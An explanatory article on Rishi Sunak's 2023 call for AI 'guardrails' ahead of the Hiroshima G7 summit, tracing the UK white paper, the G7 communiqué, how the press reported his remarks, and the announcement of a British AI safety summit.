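# Rishi Sunak's call for AI guardrails at the 2023 Hiroshima G7 summit

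## British AI policy and the G7 before the Hiroshima summit

Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. In May 2023, on his way to the G7 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, he told reporters that AI development had to go ahead "with guardrails in place" and that this would involve coordination with allies. "Guardrails" here is a loose political term for limits on how people build or use AI, which can include laws, regulators' guidance, companies' promises and software. Sunak's government had published its AI policy in March, which included no new law, and the G7 cannot make laws.

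### The G7

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum in which the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States meet each year, with the European Union taking part. According to Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, Canada joined the other six in 1976 to discuss joint responses to global crises, and the EU was first invited a year later. The presidency rotates among the seven countries in a fixed order, and Japan held it in 2023. The country holding it chooses the year's priorities, hosts the leaders and decides which groups of ministers should meet beforehand.

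The G7 is not based on a treaty, has no permanent secretariat and works by consensus. The leaders end each summit with a communiqué, an agreed written statement, which The Canadian Encyclopedia's *G7 (Group of Seven)* describes as non-binding. Courts cannot enforce it, and if one government ignores part of it, the others can do little more than object. A G7 statement on AI would therefore bind British companies only if Parliament or a British regulator acted on it. G7 agreements still have influence because, as the German Federal Ministry of Health points out in *The Group of Seven*, the members have enough combined political and economic power that many other countries and international organisations look to their decisions.

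### The AI white paper of 29 March 2023

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented to Parliament the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It was a white paper, the kind of document in which a British government sets out policy, often before introducing a bill. Here ministers planned no bill, at least at first. They named five principles for the development and use of AI in every part of the economy:

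- safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and withstand attack;
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, within reason, how the system reaches its results;
- fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine anyone's legal rights;
- accountability and governance: an identifiable person or organisation should answer for what a system does;
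- contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

These principles had no legal force of their own. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and competition, would each interpret them in their own field. The UK government ruled out creating a new AI regulator. Central government officials would instead monitor how the scheme worked, look for risks that fell between regulators, and support "sandboxes", in which several regulators at once help innovators bring a product to market.

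The scheme was designed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example that asking a chatbot to summarise a long article carries very different risks from asking the same chatbot for medical advice. Many existing laws already covered such uses. The Equality Act 2010 can apply to discriminatory results from an AI system, data protection law requires personal data to be processed fairly, and product safety law may cover toys and medical devices that contain AI. The UK government admitted that these laws left gaps. It described a fictional insurer that wants to set premiums by algorithm and has to work out how equality, data protection, consumer and financial services law fit together, with no common principles to guide it. The government proposed the five principles to address this problem.

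The government did not propose a statute. Donelan wrote in the foreword that rushing "to legislate too early" would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". Rigid requirements could also hold back innovation and slow the state's response to changes in the technology, and regulators already knew their own sectors. Britain had left the EU and could write its own rules, which ministers hoped would attract AI companies from abroad. They argued for a framework largely on grounds of trust, since people who feared AI would not adopt it and the country would miss the economic benefits.

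Ministers qualified the refusal with the word "initially". They expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without one. The duty would not have bound companies. The UK government also promised to work with other countries to make their different regimes compatible, partly to help British firms sell abroad, so coordination with allies was already official policy seven weeks before Sunak spoke of it.

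### The £100 million taskforce

On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million in start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models are AI systems that developers train on huge quantities of text, images or other data and can then adapt to many tasks; the best known are those behind chatbots. Ministers had announced the taskforce in March and modelled it on the body that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. It was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

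The taskforce's purpose at that point was mainly economic. It was to give Britain "sovereign" capability in foundation models, encourage their use across the economy and keep the country competitive. It would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The announcement also emphasised safety, mostly as a condition for achieving these aims. Donelan argued that safe and reliable systems would give the public and business the confidence to adopt the technology. The government did not rename the body the Frontier AI Taskforce until 7 September 2023, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

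The press release also briefly recounted a Cabinet meeting from the week before, at which ministers had agreed on the need for "regulation that keeps people safe without preventing innovation". The phrase described the white paper, and Sunak would say something similar to reporters a month later.

### Pressure for something stronger

The white paper appeared as public interest in AI was growing rapidly. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By the end of April, the Taipei Times (2023) was calling ChatGPT the fastest-growing app in history.

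*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk of Tesla, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, also wanted new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, outside audits, and legal liability for the harm that AI causes. The institute dates the letter 22 March, but it reached the news on 29 March, the day the British government published its white paper and declined to create a new AI regulator. The German broadcaster DW covered both in *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). Johanna Björklund, a researcher at Umeå University, told reporters that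 the letter was meant to "raise hype" and asked for more transparency instead of a pause.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped lay the groundwork for current AI, confirmed that he had left Google. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he had told the New York Times he worried about convincing fakes, lost jobs and malicious users. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

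Two days later Patrick Vallance, who had stepped down in April as the government's chief scientific adviser, gave evidence to MPs. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he warned that the effect on jobs "could be as big as the industrial revolution was". He said that output first fell in the industrial revolution as people moved between jobs, and the benefit came afterwards, so the country should work out early which sectors AI would affect most and how to retrain people. One possible benefit of AI was that doctors might have more time for each patient.

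Vallance's position on domestic regulation was close to the white paper's. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would not regulate the advance of the technology but would think very carefully about its applications, and that he saw little sense in Britain pausing alone and falling behind. He also doubted that the state should try to build a large language model to rival those of the big companies, and said it needed to be able to "use, probe and work with" them instead. He pushed more for an international approach. When the MP Katherine Fletcher asked whether AI needed a counterpart to the UN climate conferences, he replied that no country could protect itself alone and that there had to be an international position.

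The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law in Britain, opened a review of foundation models on 4 May. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), its launch document, presented the review as part of its response to the white paper and noted that hundreds of millions of people were starting to use AI chatbots. The authority would examine whether a few large firms could come to control the models, how that would affect competition in other markets such as search, and whether false or misleading output might harm consumers. It planned to report in early September.

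The review put the March policy into practice, with a regulator using its existing powers to study AI within its own remit, although newspaper readers could take it as a sign that Britain was getting tougher. This approach had limits. The Competition and Markets Authority excluded job losses, copyright, privacy, and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can), on the ground that other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with them. Existing law could be applied to copyright and privacy, but no British regulator was responsible for the dangers that worried Hinton and the letter's signatories.

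### The digital ministers in Takasaki, and the American push

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. Their governments wanted different approaches to AI regulation. The EU was preparing a law, the AI Act, and its lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft that week. Japan's economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that the host country hoped for "agile or flexible governance" rather than "preemptive, catch-all regulation", according to the Taipei Times.

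The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) did not require Britain to change its white paper or the EU to soften its act. The ministers agreed that AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based", with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, and should preserve "an open and enabling environment" for developers. They accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", and counted both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks among the tools for making AI trustworthy. They also planned further G7 discussions on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, covering subjects such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation, and encouraged the G7 leaders to take note of their work at the Hiroshima summit.

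AI was not on the early agenda for the Hiroshima summit, David Sanger reported in the New York Times article *Ukraine and China will dominate G-7 summit, but a new threat lurks*. After GPT-4 came out, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, began calling his counterparts in other capitals to seek a common discussion. American officials told Sanger that even a vague conversation could help establish the shared principles that companies are primarily responsible for the safety of their products and should disclose what kind of data they trained a system on. Sanger was doubtful because earlier G7 talks on cybersecurity, a simpler matter, had usually "descended into platitudes".

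Sullivan said aboard the president's plane on 17 May that AI would be "a substantial topic of conversation". He added that Biden would tell the other leaders about his recent meeting with the heads of American AI companies, and that he wanted to manage the risks in close coordination with "the advanced democracies of the world", according to the White House transcript, *Press Gaggle by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Sunak's talk of working with allies therefore matched what Washington was already asking for.

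### What "guardrails" could mean

At Takasaki, the French minister for digital transition, Jean-Noël Barrot, had rejected a pause and said that innovation should continue "within certain guardrails that democracies have to set". The Taipei Times reported the remark alongside his plans to exempt some small developers from parts of the EU's coming AI Act, so by "guardrails" he evidently meant legislation of that kind. The duties under discussion that spring included labelling AI-generated images and music, and companies can expect a penalty for breaking such a law.

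Regulators' guidance is a milder measure that explains how existing legal requirements apply to a new product and needs no vote in Parliament. In 2022, for example, the British medicines regulator published a roadmap for clarifying what manufacturers must do when they put AI into a medical device. The UK government cited the roadmap in the white paper as a model of good practice.

After the Hiroshima summit, the G7's digital ministers proposed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, in a statement on 7 September (G7, 2023). One draft principle would have developers report publicly what their models can and cannot do. A company that accepts such a code and then neglects it risks embarrassment, but the code imposes no fine.

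The same G7 list included watermarking, a technical safeguard in which a developer's software adds a signal to AI-generated content so that others can identify it later. The categories overlap, since a law can require a watermark and a company can add one voluntarily. The ministers used the word "guardrails" broadly, calling for "appropriate guardrails, based on risks" and leaving each country to choose between legal frameworks, voluntary commitments and other instruments.

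Readers who had just learned about Hinton, the pause letter and the EU's draft act could reasonably take Sunak's call for guardrails as notice of a law. Readers who knew the white paper could also take it as a description of the five principles and the regulators beginning to apply them. The phrase "in place" fits both readings, because it can refer to guardrails that already exist or to ones a government has yet to build. The mention of allies fits both as well, because the allies had agreed less than three weeks earlier that each could use different instruments.

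## What Sunak said, what the G7 agreed, and how both were reported

### The remark

Sunak spoke to the political reporters travelling with him, and their news organisations printed different parts of what he said. The Press Association, a British news agency, published the longest continuous passage, in a story LBC ran as *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). In it, Sunak first said that AI could help the economy, society and public services if people used it safely and securely. He said this had to happen "with guardrails in place, and that has been our regulatory approach".

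International Business Times UK's *The UK will lead on limiting the dangers of artificial intelligence* includes Sunak's next sentence. He said the government had taken "a deliberately iterative approach" because the technology was changing quickly and he wanted regulation that could change with it. He also wanted "coordination with our allies". *Sunak vows to establish AI guardrails*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, includes a further passage in which he credited Britain with "a track record of being in a leadership position" and of bringing people together. His example was the Online Safety Bill, then before Parliament, which would make websites and apps do more to protect their users, especially children, from harmful material.

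Taken as a whole, Sunak's remark mostly described what the government was already doing. Guardrails "had been" the approach, and ministers "had taken" an iterative one. He promised no bill, regulator or date. His only statement about the future was that he wanted regulation that could evolve, which leaves room for new rules without committing anyone to them.

### Where and when he said it

News organisations placed the remark in at least three settings. The Guardian and the IET reported that Sunak made it on the plane to Japan, and The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* also says he spoke on the way there. The Press Association wrote of journalists "travelling with him in Japan". Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) says he spoke to reporters at the summit.

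Sunak most likely made the AI remark in a conversation with journalists on the flight to Japan. ITV News' *PM backs away from manifesto pledge to cut immigration* (17 May 2023) carried a photograph of him in a "huddle" with journalists on board and reported what he told them about migration. BBC News' *PM refuses to commit to migration level pledge* drew on the same conversation, and a Press Association report in the Jersey Evening Post dated the migration answers to Wednesday, 17 May. Bloomberg added that Sunak had discussed AI regulation with other leaders earlier that week at a summit of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. He spoke there on 16 May, the day before the flight, according to the Council of Europe's programme.

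The Press Association's wording leaves open the possibility of a second conversation in Japan. Sunak spent 18 May there, and the UK government's *PM to agree historic UK-Japan Accord ahead of G7* lists a naval base and a business reception in Tokyo on his itinerary. He then met the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in Hiroshima, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *G7 Hiroshima Summit (Previous Day)* (2023). Bloomberg's version, however, cannot be strictly right. Its story is timed at 9 pm UTC on 18 May, which was 6 am on 19 May in Hiroshima, and the leaders did not start their first session until early that afternoon.

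The timestamps also suggest an embargo, under which journalists receive material early and agree to publish it at a set hour. Bloomberg's report is timed at 9 pm UTC, which was 10 pm in Britain, and LBC's copy of the Press Association report is timed at 10:04 pm the same evening. Sunak's answers on migration had come out a day earlier, so reporters probably held the AI remarks for the following night. None of these reports mentions an embargo, so this is an inference from the timing.

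The Press Association reported Sunak's remark alongside BT's announcement, on 18 May, that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of AI. Sunak had probably spoken the day before, which makes it less likely that he was responding to the cuts. In summarising his position, the agency also named jobs and disinformation as threats, but neither appears in the words it quoted from him.

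### From the quotations to the headlines

A round-trip seat on Sunak's plane cost around £10,000, according to Reaction's *Sunak's Japan trip could have gone a lot worse*, and the journalists on board were under pressure to file stories that would make headlines. When he spoke to them about AI, Sunak had cautiously restated existing policy.

The largest change was in the tense. Sunak had said that guardrails were already the British approach, but the Press Association's headline had him vow that they "will be put in place", and a shorter version in the Jersey Evening Post opened with the statement that they "are to be put in place". The IET also used "vows". The Press Association included his remark about existing policy lower down, but Bloomberg and the IET ended the quotation at "in place" and left it out, which made his description of British policy sound like a demand.

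Sunak's own claim somewhat overstated the UK's progress, though. The white paper was seven weeks old, and regulators had hardly begun to apply its non-binding principles. Journalists therefore had some reason to describe the guardrails as planned rather than already in place.

International Business Times UK and the Guardian both reported in their headlines that Britain "will lead" on guardrails. In the published quotations, Sunak claimed only that Britain had led in the past. He obviously meant listeners to infer that it would lead in future, and he made that claim himself a few days later.

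Bloomberg made the largest change to Sunak's remarks on international cooperation, reporting him as saying that G7 countries "will coordinate" on AI regulations. The Press Association reported that he expected his discussions with other leaders to continue at the summit, and International Business Times UK reported that he wanted coordination. Neither of these accounts describes an agreement, and Sunak could not announce one for six other governments that had not yet met.

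The Telegraph linked the guardrails to protecting children. It was probably drawing on Sunak's mention of the Online Safety Bill, which he had cited as an example of British leadership in regulating technology. Child safety was central to that bill, but he does not seem to have said it was the purpose of AI guardrails.

Later reports placed Sunak's remarks at the summit, although he had made them to reporters on the plane. Asia Economy's *G7 Faces Risks of 'Supermassive Machine Intelligence'*, from South Korea, reported that he spoke at the summit on 19 May and said G7 leaders would cooperate on regulation. The date is understandable, because it was already the morning of the 19th in Seoul when Bloomberg published. Gizmodo described him at the summit "advising other leaders" to concentrate on regulatory measures.

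### Whether his tone had hardened

The Press Association said the comments marked "a hardening in tone towards AI", and contrasted them with the white paper's "pro-innovation" title. The National used the same phrase, but its article closely follows the agency's copy, so both reports reflect one journalist's judgement.

There was other evidence for it. In *PM remarks at the opening session of the Council of Europe*, Sunak had called for action on cyber security and AI as part of confronting threats "before they become too big to deal with". His language differed from that of the white paper, which described hopes of attracting companies from abroad. International Business Times UK cited government sources who said the speed of progress was causing concern at the centre of the British civil service that the approach had been too relaxed. It also quoted Stuart Russell, a researcher who had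 signed the pause letter. He had summed up British policy the week before as "Nothing to see here. Carry on as you were before."

Sunak's official spokesman went further than the prime minister. He told reporters there was a recognition that AI was a problem that "can't be solved by any one country acting unilaterally". International Business Times UK also quoted him as saying it "needs to be done collectively". He described the British approach as "nimble and iterative" and said its starting point was safety and reassuring the public. In March, ministers had instead emphasised innovation.

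*How Rishi Sunak is trying to strike a balance on AI regulation*, in the London business newspaper City AM, made the fullest case for a change of direction. It argued that Sunak's choice of the G7 to suggest a tilt towards control was no coincidence, and that the government was "at least recalibrating". It read his comments as an admission that Britain might need new regulations. But Sunak was answering reporters on a plane, which is weak evidence that he chose the setting deliberately. City AM also described him standing alongside the president of the European Commission to call for guardrails, which combined two separate remarks.

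It is reasonable to say that the government's tone hardened between March and May, but there is little evidence that its policy did. Sunak and his spokesman talked more about safety in May than the government had in March, and neither added a measure to the plan. Ministers had already said in the white paper that they might later place a duty on regulators and that they would work with other countries.

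### The opening session

The G7 leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on 19 May, which began at about 1.45 pm and lasted some 80 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), a Japanese-language summary with extracts from the communiqué. They also covered the themes of the summit, the world economy, clean energy, supply chains and trade. They agreed that generative AI and immersive technologies, such as virtual worlds, needed governance in line with G7 values. They decided that ministers should promptly begin discussing generative AI, under the name "Hiroshima AI Process", and report the results within the year. Kishida is the only leader named in the summary, so it does not show what Sunak contributed.

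Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, spoke about AI in the same session. IEU Monitoring's *Quotes from President von der Leyen at the first session* (2023) reproduces her remarks, which are mostly about clean technology and end with three sentences on AI. She said AI had great potential benefits, but "we need to agree to guardrails to develop AI in the EU". She wanted systems to be accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, wherever they came from.

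By "guardrails", von der Leyen meant a law that the EU had to settle for itself, the AI Act. EU lawmakers had agreed on a tough set of rules for it the week before. Sunak had used the same word for a policy whose main feature was the absence of such a law. Clark (2023), in *Artificial intelligence 'guard rails' needed, EU and UK leaders agree*, for the regulatory news service MLex, reported the agreement in the headline but noted in the article that the two were taking "divergent approaches". Clark wrote that von der Leyen was echoing Sunak. She may have been, although the French minister Jean-Noël Barrot had used the word in Takasaki three weeks earlier.

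The Financial Times combined the two remarks in a story that survives as Today in the Markets' *G7 calls for ‘guardrails’ on artificial intelligence*. It opened by reporting that G7 leaders had called for guardrails, then named von der Leyen and Sunak among those who had done so at the summit. It quoted no other leader on the point. Von der Leyen had been speaking about the EU, and Sunak had most likely spoken two days earlier on a plane. The story fairly noted that governments had little concrete agreement on how to police AI, but its headline was less cautious. The Philippine outlet Inquirer repeated both quotations under an even broader headline, *G7 Leaders Call For AI Regulations*.

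### Paragraph 38 of the communiqué

The leaders issued their communiqué, the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), on 20 May. AI appears in one line of the preamble, the last in a long list of aims, and then in paragraph 38 of 66. In that paragraph, the leaders first admit that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace", then cover AI, virtual worlds and quantum computing together.

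The order on AI went to the governments' own ministers. The leaders told them to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, in cooperation with two other bodies. One was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does research and sets standards for mostly wealthy countries. The other was the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that runs practical projects on the technology. The subject was to be generative AI, and the leaders suggested five topics:

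- governance;
- protection of intellectual property, including copyright;
- transparency;
- foreign manipulation of information, including disinformation;
- responsible use of the technology.

Even these topics were optional, because the discussions "could include" them. The list omits the dangers that worried Geoffrey Hinton, though safety appears elsewhere in the paragraph, as a value and as something for governments to prioritise in their work with technology companies. The leaders placed no obligation on any company and did not ask ministers to draft one.

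The deadline is unclear. In English, the leaders asked for the process to be established "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean that the talks should begin, take place or finish by December. In the provisional Japanese translation, ministers are to create the process within the year. The summary of the working lunch sets the strictest deadline, calling for results by the end of the year. Before the communiqué appeared, Gulf News also reported the agreement as calling for results by then, based on the leaders' statement on Friday the 19th.

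The leaders also wrote that "approaches and policy instruments" for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members", nearly the words their digital ministers had used in Takasaki. Each government could again keep its own policy. The leaders wanted "interoperability", meaning national systems compatible enough for companies to work under several of them. They also encouraged common technical standards and "tools for trustworthy AI". The Washington think tank CSIS explained in *The Path to Trustworthy AI* that such tools ranged from regulation to audits and certification schemes.

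Hiroki Habuka, a researcher at CSIS, told Gulf News that it would be difficult to set an international standard for regulating generative AI because even G7 countries differed over which values were appropriate. He thought governments should use "hard law if there is a major problem", but that an overly detailed law would fall behind the technology. His comment helps explain why seven governments and the EU could agree so quickly to hold talks, since they had left the difficult part to the ministers.

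The word "guardrail" does not appear in the communiqué's 66 paragraphs. The closest word, "safeguard", appears several times, and in paragraph 38 it concerns intellectual property. The communiqué therefore does not support the claim that the G7 had called for guardrails, unless "guardrails" covers any interest in governing AI. Later, in October, when the G7 had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) described the Hiroshima process as set up "to promote guardrails".

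Reporters who worked from the communiqué stayed closer to it. Komiya and Mukherjee's (2023) Reuters report, *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*, led with the standards and the leaders' acceptance that their approaches might differ. RTÉ's report, under the same headline, described a working group on issues "from copyright to disinformation". Dawn (2023), in Pakistan, called the Hiroshima AI Process a ministerial forum. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) also describes the summit's decision in modest terms, calling the process "a forum for further discussion".

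### Sunak's closing press conference

Sunak devoted four sentences to AI in *PM remarks at the G7 Press Conference*, at the end of the summit. He called it a new theme of the summit and mentioned its huge benefits. He said it had to be developed "safely, securely, and fairly", and that this would take international cooperation, which the UK was "in a natural position to lead".

He said this in the part of his speech on economic security, after discussing almost £18 billion of Japanese investment in Britain and the G7's position on China. The part on national security dealt with illegal migration and Ukraine. He did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, regulation or guardrails. The reporters also had other priorities. The first question, from Chris Mason of the BBC, was about a speeding ticket given to the home secretary, Suella Braverman, and Sunak replied by asking whether Mason had any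 questions about the summit.

On the plane, Sunak had pointed to Britain's record. In Hiroshima he went further and said that the country should lead, though he did not say how. The word "guardrails" appeared again on 24 May, in the UK government's account of his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

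## From Hiroshima to the announcement of a British summit

### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May 2023, three days after the Hiroshima summit ended, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their companies made some of the most capable general-purpose models of the time, known as frontier AI. Chloe Smith, who was technology secretary while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave, also attended.

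Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), uses the word "guardrails" twice without defining it. Sunak told the visitors that AI would succeed only with "the right guardrails in place", so that the public could trust it. He also said Britain was well placed to lead international discussion of "the measures and guardrails that are needed". This second phrase implied that some guardrails were still missing and that governments would have to work them out together, whereas a week earlier he had described guardrails as the existing British approach. But the statement also defended the white paper as a deliberately "agile response" and announced no change to it.

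Sunak and the company heads discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", or dangers to humanity's survival, which the G7 leaders had not included in their list of topics. The remedies they discussed in Downing Street were mild by comparison: safety measures, "voluntary actions" that the companies were considering, and possible ways for countries to cooperate on safety and regulation. The three company heads also agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose work on safety would "inform international approaches". Safety had been a secondary aim when ministers funded the taskforce in April.

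According to the joint statement, AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour, "as agreed at the G7". The leaders had agreed to less than this in the Hiroshima communiqué, in which they only ordered talks.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak got each of the three to agree to let British officials test new models before release. The statement did not mention this agreement, which was the most concrete result of the meeting. Sunak announced it on 12 June, at a technology conference in London, as a commitment to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that meant. The companies had agreed to the wording but not to the technical details, such as whether the government would receive copies of the models or only a link to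 them.

### Pressure from MPs and researchers

The Guardian reported on 26 May that Sunak was pressing allies for an international agreement on AI. The same day, he met Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Darlington. *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI* (Churchill, 2023), in the Daily Mail, reported that the two men had discussed an international agency to police the technology, and that Sunak thought the white paper was already out of date. Sunak's own MPs also wanted Britain to host an annual international summit on AI. Katherine Fletcher had raised a similar idea with Patrick Vallance three weeks earlier.

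Downing Street's account of the Pichai meeting, which Churchill quoted, was more restrained. It mentioned "the right regulatory guardrails" and the need to keep driving innovation, but not an agency or a summit. The Daily Mail also reported that Sunak and the AI bosses had acknowledged that AI posed "existential risks" without effective new regulation, but their joint statement said only that they had discussed such risks.

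On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three company heads who had visited Downing Street signed it. The company heads' signatures made it harder for the government to dismiss the warning as hostile to the industry.

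Sunak responded at the end of May that he had been discussing the problem with G7 leaders and would do so again in the United States. He linked his concern to the G7 a week before he announced a British summit, but his remark does not show that the other leaders had asked Britain to hold one.

### The global AI watchdog

On 3 June the Times reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The IAEA promotes nuclear safety standards and checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear technology to military use. According to NDTV's summary of the story, an unnamed British minister called the UK "the best place" for any new body because many leading companies already had a strong presence there. The government might recruit quickly if Sunak went ahead, but the plans were "at an early stage".

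The idea already had a prominent supporter in the industry. *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a post on the forum LessWrong summarising a press report, notes that Altman had promoted an IAEA-style body and had met Sunak the week before. According to the report, Sunak also wanted to host an international summit and planned to raise both the summit and the watchdog with President Biden. Britain could call a summit by itself, but a watchdog would need many governments to give up some control.

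Government sources had told the Guardian only days earlier that a new international body was not realistic. Both reports could be true, since Downing Street could consider an idea that officials expected to fail. But the Times's own government source gave little support to the idea of a new agency, saying that Sunak was "very alive to the need for international alignment", which governments can pursue without one. An inspectorate like the IAEA also needs members willing to let inspectors in, and even the G7 countries had not agreed on a common policy.

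Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thought Britain had a weak case to be the centre of AI regulation. Writing on the legal blog Inforrm in June, he noted that the EU was close to finishing its AI Act, that Japan had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019, and that Washington and Brussels had just set up three joint expert groups on AI. It was unclear what Britain would add. He also doubted that other countries would want to copy the white paper, which Britain's data protection regulator and others had already criticised.

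Sanchez-Graells questioned Sunak's motives too, suggesting that a government trying to build up "British AI" might want to steer global standards in its favour. He was less convincing when he wrote that experts agreed the risk of extinction was close to zero, since Hinton and Bengio had recently signed a statement to the contrary.

Other commentators saw more promise in the plan. One commentator in *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*, The Week's round-up of press opinion, thought Britain offered "a temperate middle ground" between Europe's strictness and America's looser approach, and listed its commercial lawyers and Google DeepMind's London base among its advantages. The Economist welcomed Sunak's energy but was more doubtful about his plans for a global hub.

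Sunak himself contributed to the continuing reports about a watchdog. His announcement of 7 June proposed no regulator, but Agence France-Presse, in the South China Morning Post, reported that he was pitching for a future one to be based in London. On 12 June he said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to Silicon UK's *PM*. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) presented this as a bid to host a global regulator. The phrase could also mean a place where governments meet to discuss rules, which is closer to what he had announced.

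### The announcement of 7 June

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during his visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* says in its opening summary that the summit would bring together "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers" to agree safety measures for evaluating and monitoring the most significant risks. The main text is less ambitious, saying that participants would "consider" the risks of AI, including frontier systems, and discuss how countries could reduce them together. The government gave no venue or guest list, and no date beyond "this autumn".

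In its press release, the government wrote that Sunak had recently discussed AI with all the G7's members, who "were united in their ambition to take a shared approach" at Hiroshima. They were united only in wanting to hold talks. The government also promised that the summit would "build on recent discussions at the G7, OECD and Global Partnership on AI".

Sunak's spokesman said the summit would run alongside the G7 talks. The two therefore had separate organisers and partly separate subjects, since the British summit would concentrate on safety. It would also include company leaders.

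Much of the release promoted Britain as a place to do business. The UK government said the country's AI industry contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices, and welcomed the American software company Palantir's decision to base its European AI work in the UK. It also said that leaving the EU let Britain act faster. Hassabis and Amodei praised the summit in the release. The release supports Sanchez-Graells's point that the government had an economic interest in leading the discussion, though the government may also have been sincerely concerned about safety.

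Sunak met Biden at the White House on 8 June and got the support he needed. At their press conference, Biden said the United States was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall" and to bring together a group of nations (Biden, 2023, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*). He said the two governments were "in lockstep". He also said he wanted watermarks on everything AI produced, though he admitted he was overstating it.

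A journalist asked Sunak how regulating AI would go any better than global efforts on climate change. He answered that leaders had to put guardrails in place, and that he and Biden had "a very good conversation on this" in one of the Hiroshima sessions. He said they were "aligned in wanting to discuss with other countries what those guardrails should be". His answer is some of the best evidence from the time that the G7 summit contributed to the British one. It also shows that, three weeks after his remark on the plane, Sunak still thought the content of the guardrails was for governments to settle.

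The two governments put the American commitment in writing in an economic agreement released the same day, the White House's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023). In it, the United States welcomed the summit and promised to "attend at a high level". Both countries welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process and other international work on AI, but recognised "the need to go further". They wanted the summit to produce "targeted, rapid international action" on safety at the frontier of AI.

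The UK government's *PM and President Biden of the USA meeting* (2023), Downing Street's short account of the talks, does not mention the summit. It records only that the leaders agreed on the urgency of international cooperation on safe AI. The omission probably means little, because Sunak had announced the summit the day before and both men discussed it in public.

### Whether it was the first

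The headline of the press release wrongly calls the meeting the "first global summit on Artificial Intelligence". On 15 and 16 February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, had already taken part in a summit in The Hague on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. That summit ended with a non-binding call to action.

In the text below the headline, the UK government made the narrower claim that this would be the "first major global summit on AI safety". This version is defensible because the Hague summit covered one field of use, while the British summit was to examine dangers from the most capable general-purpose systems, whoever used them. The word "major" also allows for earlier, smaller meetings. Sunak also limited the claim to safety when he spoke beside Biden, as did the Atlantic Declaration.

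Other accounts soon dropped the distinction. Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, called the British event "a world-first summit on artificial intelligence". The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, announcing that one of its fellows would help organise it, described it as the first international summit on "the responsible deployment of AI". That description was also too broad, because responsible use had been the subject in The Hague.

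### What led to the summit

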